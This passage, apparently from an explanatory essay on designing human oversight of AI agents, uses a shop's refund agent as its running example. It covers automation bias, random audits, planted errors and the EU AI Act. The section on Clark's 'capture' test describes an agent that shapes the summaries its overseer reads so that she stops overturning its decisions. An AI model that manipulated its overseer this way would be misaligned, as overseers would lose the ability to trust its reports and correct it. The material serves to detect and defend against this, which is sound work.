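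Many participants judged the messages by their tone and wording. Only 28.3% were in the group that chose their own, less revealing draft and gave privacy as a reason. Everyone drafted first, so the study can't show whether doing so helped a little. All the agent's messages contained a leak, so someone who distrusted every AI would have scored perfectly. The messages also came from older models such as GPT-4. Still, the study suggests that the employee would need a specific question, such as "Did the customer mention damage?", as well as a moment to think.

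Overseers also need more time when they must decide before seeing the agent's decision. The graders in the 2025 workshops had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most of them began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, which they found frustrating and inefficient. Hiding the agent's decision in only a small random share of cases makes more sense.

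Designers can also use those cases to measure trust. Suppose the employee refuses 20% of a certain kind of claim when she decides alone, but 35% of similar claims when she sees the agent's decision first. The agent's advice shifts her decisions by 15 percentage points. Whether that shift is good depends on which decisions were right.

### Varying how much the system explains

An adaptive system could explain more or less as the overseer's trust changes. Kumar Akash and colleagues built a version of this in *Human Trust-Based Feedback Control* (2020). Their model estimated a person's trust and workload from her behaviour while she used a decision aid. A controller then used these estimates to choose how much information the aid should show next, in order to adjust her trust. The researchers fitted the model to data from experiments with people, then compared three control policies with an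 aid that never adapted. People and the aid performed better together when the aid adapted how much information it showed.

A simplified calculation shows how such an estimate works. Suppose the shop thinks it equally likely that the employee's trust is high or low. With high trust she accepts 95% of decisions, and with low trust 60%. After she accepts three in a row, the chance that her trust is high rises from 50% to

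0.95³ / (0.95³ + 0.6³) ≈ 80%

If she had overturned the first decision instead, it would have fallen to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.4), or about 11%. The real model is more complicated because trust can change from one decision to the next.

However, acceptance doesn't always show blind trust, because Ana would also accept three decisions in a row if they were all correct. A controller that misread this would burden her with explanations she didn't need. The controller's target matters even more. Rewarding it for correct final decisions, as the shop might, gives it a reason to make Ana doubtful when the agent is weak, whereas a supplier that rewards it for acceptance will teach it which explanations stop her from objecting.

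### Training with known errors

People who have seen a system fail may check it more carefully. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the researchers recorded how much information each person looked up to verify its advice. People who had seen the aid fail during training verified its advice significantly more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough.

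This result counts against part of Lehle and Kaesmayr's argument. They argue that people watch a system less closely as it becomes more reliable, and that neither training nor a better interface can fix this. A laboratory experiment with 24 people can't show that the benefit of training lasts for years. But it suggests that training can slow the decline, and repeating the training occasionally may slow it further.

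Showing people errors can also change how much they say they trust a system. Zhang and colleagues asked about trust before the comparison of messages and again after pointing out the leaks, and trust fell significantly in some groups. They didn't test whether those people would have found the next leak unaided, and such a demonstration can make people more suspicious without making them better at finding errors.

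The share of errors in an employee's training cases also affects her trust. If the agent is wrong in half of them, she may expect an agent with a 5% error rate to fail ten times as often as it does, and start to overturn correct decisions. The shop should tell her the real rate and include plenty of correct cases that look suspicious in the training.

An overseer can also learn by experimenting. In Herrmann's example, a plant operator's AI system warns that a pump is about to fail. With a spare ready, she ignores the warning to see whether the pump keeps working. She can also raise the threshold for warnings and check whether the system would still have caught earlier failures. The shop's employee could likewise change one instruction and rerun last month's claims without sending any money. Herrmann's proposal is conceptual. Experiments on live cases are acceptable only where a mistake would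 do little harm.

### Changing the work itself

An overseer's trust also depends on what her job is like. The graders in the 2025 workshops knew they were supposed to oversee the AI, but one said the format of the answers made her fall back into her habit of grading. Two groups therefore designed screens without a button to accept each test. A reviewer could change grades and, at the end, mark the whole task as finished. This design no longer prompts her to approve every case, but it makes it harder to tell which cases she has read, so the software would have to record which ones she opened.

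The workshops also suggest that people find some errors more pleasant to correct than others. One grader looked for tests with undeserved full marks because this seemed efficient, then felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI might wrongly fail, and had a better experience. The refund employee may also prefer correcting a wrong refusal to stopping a wrong payment. The shop should measure how many of each she catches, since she could have a good average and still miss many errors of one kind. Faas and colleagues turned the graders' ideas into 12 design considerations, but didn't test whether any improved oversight.

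The study of the eight tutors lasted longer. The tutors taught statistics and, for three months, also had to review at least five conversations a week between the assistant and the course's 159 students. After six weeks they found the reviews repetitive and didn't know whether their comments changed anything. In week nine, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier comments.

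The tutors liked the filter and the sharing best, and all but one rated their mastery of the task higher than before. The other tutor's rating didn't change. But they still didn't know whether their reviews mattered, because they could see little from a single revision. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for this. The overseer's corrections have to change the system, and she has to be able to see the change.

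The study had eight participants, no comparison group and only about three weeks of the new interface, so it can't establish how much each change helped. It also didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so it offers evidence about what keeps overseers engaged but not about whether engaged overseers catch more errors. A shop employee who uses the filter to pick interesting cases will be less bored, but her findings will no longer give an unbiased estimate of the agent's error rate. The shop could still get one if software chose some of her cases at random and she chose the rest.

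Some tutors valued the reviews because they learned from the assistant's answers. That makes the job more rewarding, but an overseer who learns what a good answer is from the system becomes less able to judge it independently. Deciding some cases without the system's advice would help protect her judgement.

Lehle and Kaesmayr would change the role more radically. People would write the standards for a piece of work, and the software would not run until a person had validated them. In the shop, the employee would define what counts as damage, and the agent couldn't start using a new definition until she had approved it. Her control over the definition wouldn't depend on how attentive she is late in the afternoon. They present no test of the idea, and approving new versions could become a habit like any other approval. The shop would also still have to notice when the agent applies a good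 definition badly.

### Earned trust and managed trust

An employee may stop intervening because the agent has improved or because it has shaped what she sees. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, calls the first trust and the second capture, and proposes a test to tell them apart.

The test follows a chain of causes in which the agent's strategy determines its conduct, the overseer observes that conduct and decides whether to intervene, and her decision affects how well the agent reaches its goal. The strategy may also shape her observations directly, whatever the conduct was. Clark asks what would happen if her observations had to be truthful. Her decision not to intervene is trust if the agent's best strategy would still be worth as much to it. If that strategy would be worth less, the agent had something to gain from misleading her.

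Suppose the refund agent earns a point for every closed claim that the employee doesn't reopen, and can earn at most 990 points on 1,000 claims when she reads the summaries it writes. If it could also earn 990 points when she reads truthful summaries, it gains nothing by shaping the summaries. If it could earn at most 960 points with truthful ones, shaping the summaries gains it up to 30 points.

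The test has limits, most of which Clark acknowledges. It shows that an agent could benefit from misleading its overseer, but not that it does. It also becomes less useful as systems get harder to understand. When the overseer can no longer evaluate the agent's conduct, the test counts any decline in her interventions as capture, even if nobody has deceived her, and she cannot tell whether anyone has.

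The shop can run a cruder test. In each of 1,000 checks, software randomly shows the employee either the agent's summary or the customer's original email and photographs. At 50 checks a day, this takes 20 working days. Suppose she correctly overturns eight of 500 decisions using the summaries and 20 of 500 using the originals. If the summaries made no difference, a gap this large would arise only about 2% of the time, so they are probably keeping her from finding errors.

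This test measures the effect on her but not what the agent would gain, and clumsy summaries would produce the same gap as manipulative ones. A third group of cases, with equally short summaries from separate software, would help to explain the gap. If she overturned just as few decisions in that group, the problem would be the length of the summaries, and the shop could fix it without concluding that the agent had manipulated her.

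### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider either builds in the necessary measures or specifies measures for the organisation that uses the system. As appropriate and proportionate, these must enable the overseer to

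- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults,
- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output, and
- intervene or stop it safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements largely overlap with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight.

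The Act doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch errors at a particular rate. Lehle and Kaesmayr note that Article 14 is abstract and leaves the mechanisms to providers and the organisations that use their systems. The duty on automation bias is especially easy to meet formally. An on-screen warning may make overseers aware of the bias, but Bahner's experiment suggests that experiencing some of the system's failures would help them more. A measured catch rate would be much better evidence than the presence of a warning that the design works.

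These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

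An agent that decides ordinary refunds is probably not on the list, but the list includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers. If the shop used one to score the employee's reviews, that system could be high-risk even if the agent she reviews isn't.

### The refund desk redesigned

Suppose the agent's error rate on the 200 larger claims a day has fallen to 0.5%, so the shop no longer needs to check them all. The employee's eight hours might then look like this:

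- For two hours, she checks 20 larger claims that software has picked at random. She reads the original emails, and for ten of the claims she decides before she sees what the agent did.
- For three hours, she handles up to 30 claims that the agent has marked as uncertain.
- For one hour, she revises the agent's instructions, reruns old claims to see the effect, and discusses disputed cases with a colleague.
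- The other two hours are for appeals and breaks.

The shop plants two errors a day among her cases. It has told her that it does this, and it shows her afterwards which ones she missed. Once a month it asks her how many of 100 claims of each kind she thinks the agent gets right, and compares her answers with the estimates from the random checks. Each week she sees which of her corrections changed the agent's instructions.

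The shop also decides in advance what would make it check more.

| Measure | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors in the random checks | Three within ten working days | Check every larger claim, with extra staff, until someone finds the cause |
| Planted errors caught | Fewer than 42 of the last 60 | Add a second reviewer, and look at her workload and screen before blaming her |
| Errors among claims the agent didn't mark as uncertain | As common as among the marked claims | Stop using the marks to choose cases, and check more at random |
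| Correct overturns with originals and with summaries, in a test twice a year | Clearly more with originals | Show originals in every check and examine the summaries |
| Changes by the supplier | Any update | Start a new sample at a higher checking rate |

If the agent's error rate stays at 0.5% and she catches 80% of errors, she has about a 5% chance of finding at least three errors through the random checks in a given ten-day period. If the error rate rises to 5%, she will usually find three within about four days.

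The shop has to read the first two measures together. Suppose she finds errors in 1% of her random checks in each of two months, but her catch rate on planted errors falls from 80% in the first month to 40% in the second. The estimated error rate has then doubled, from 1.25% to 2.5%. So before the shop checks less because she reports fewer errors, it should make sure that she still catches the planted ones.
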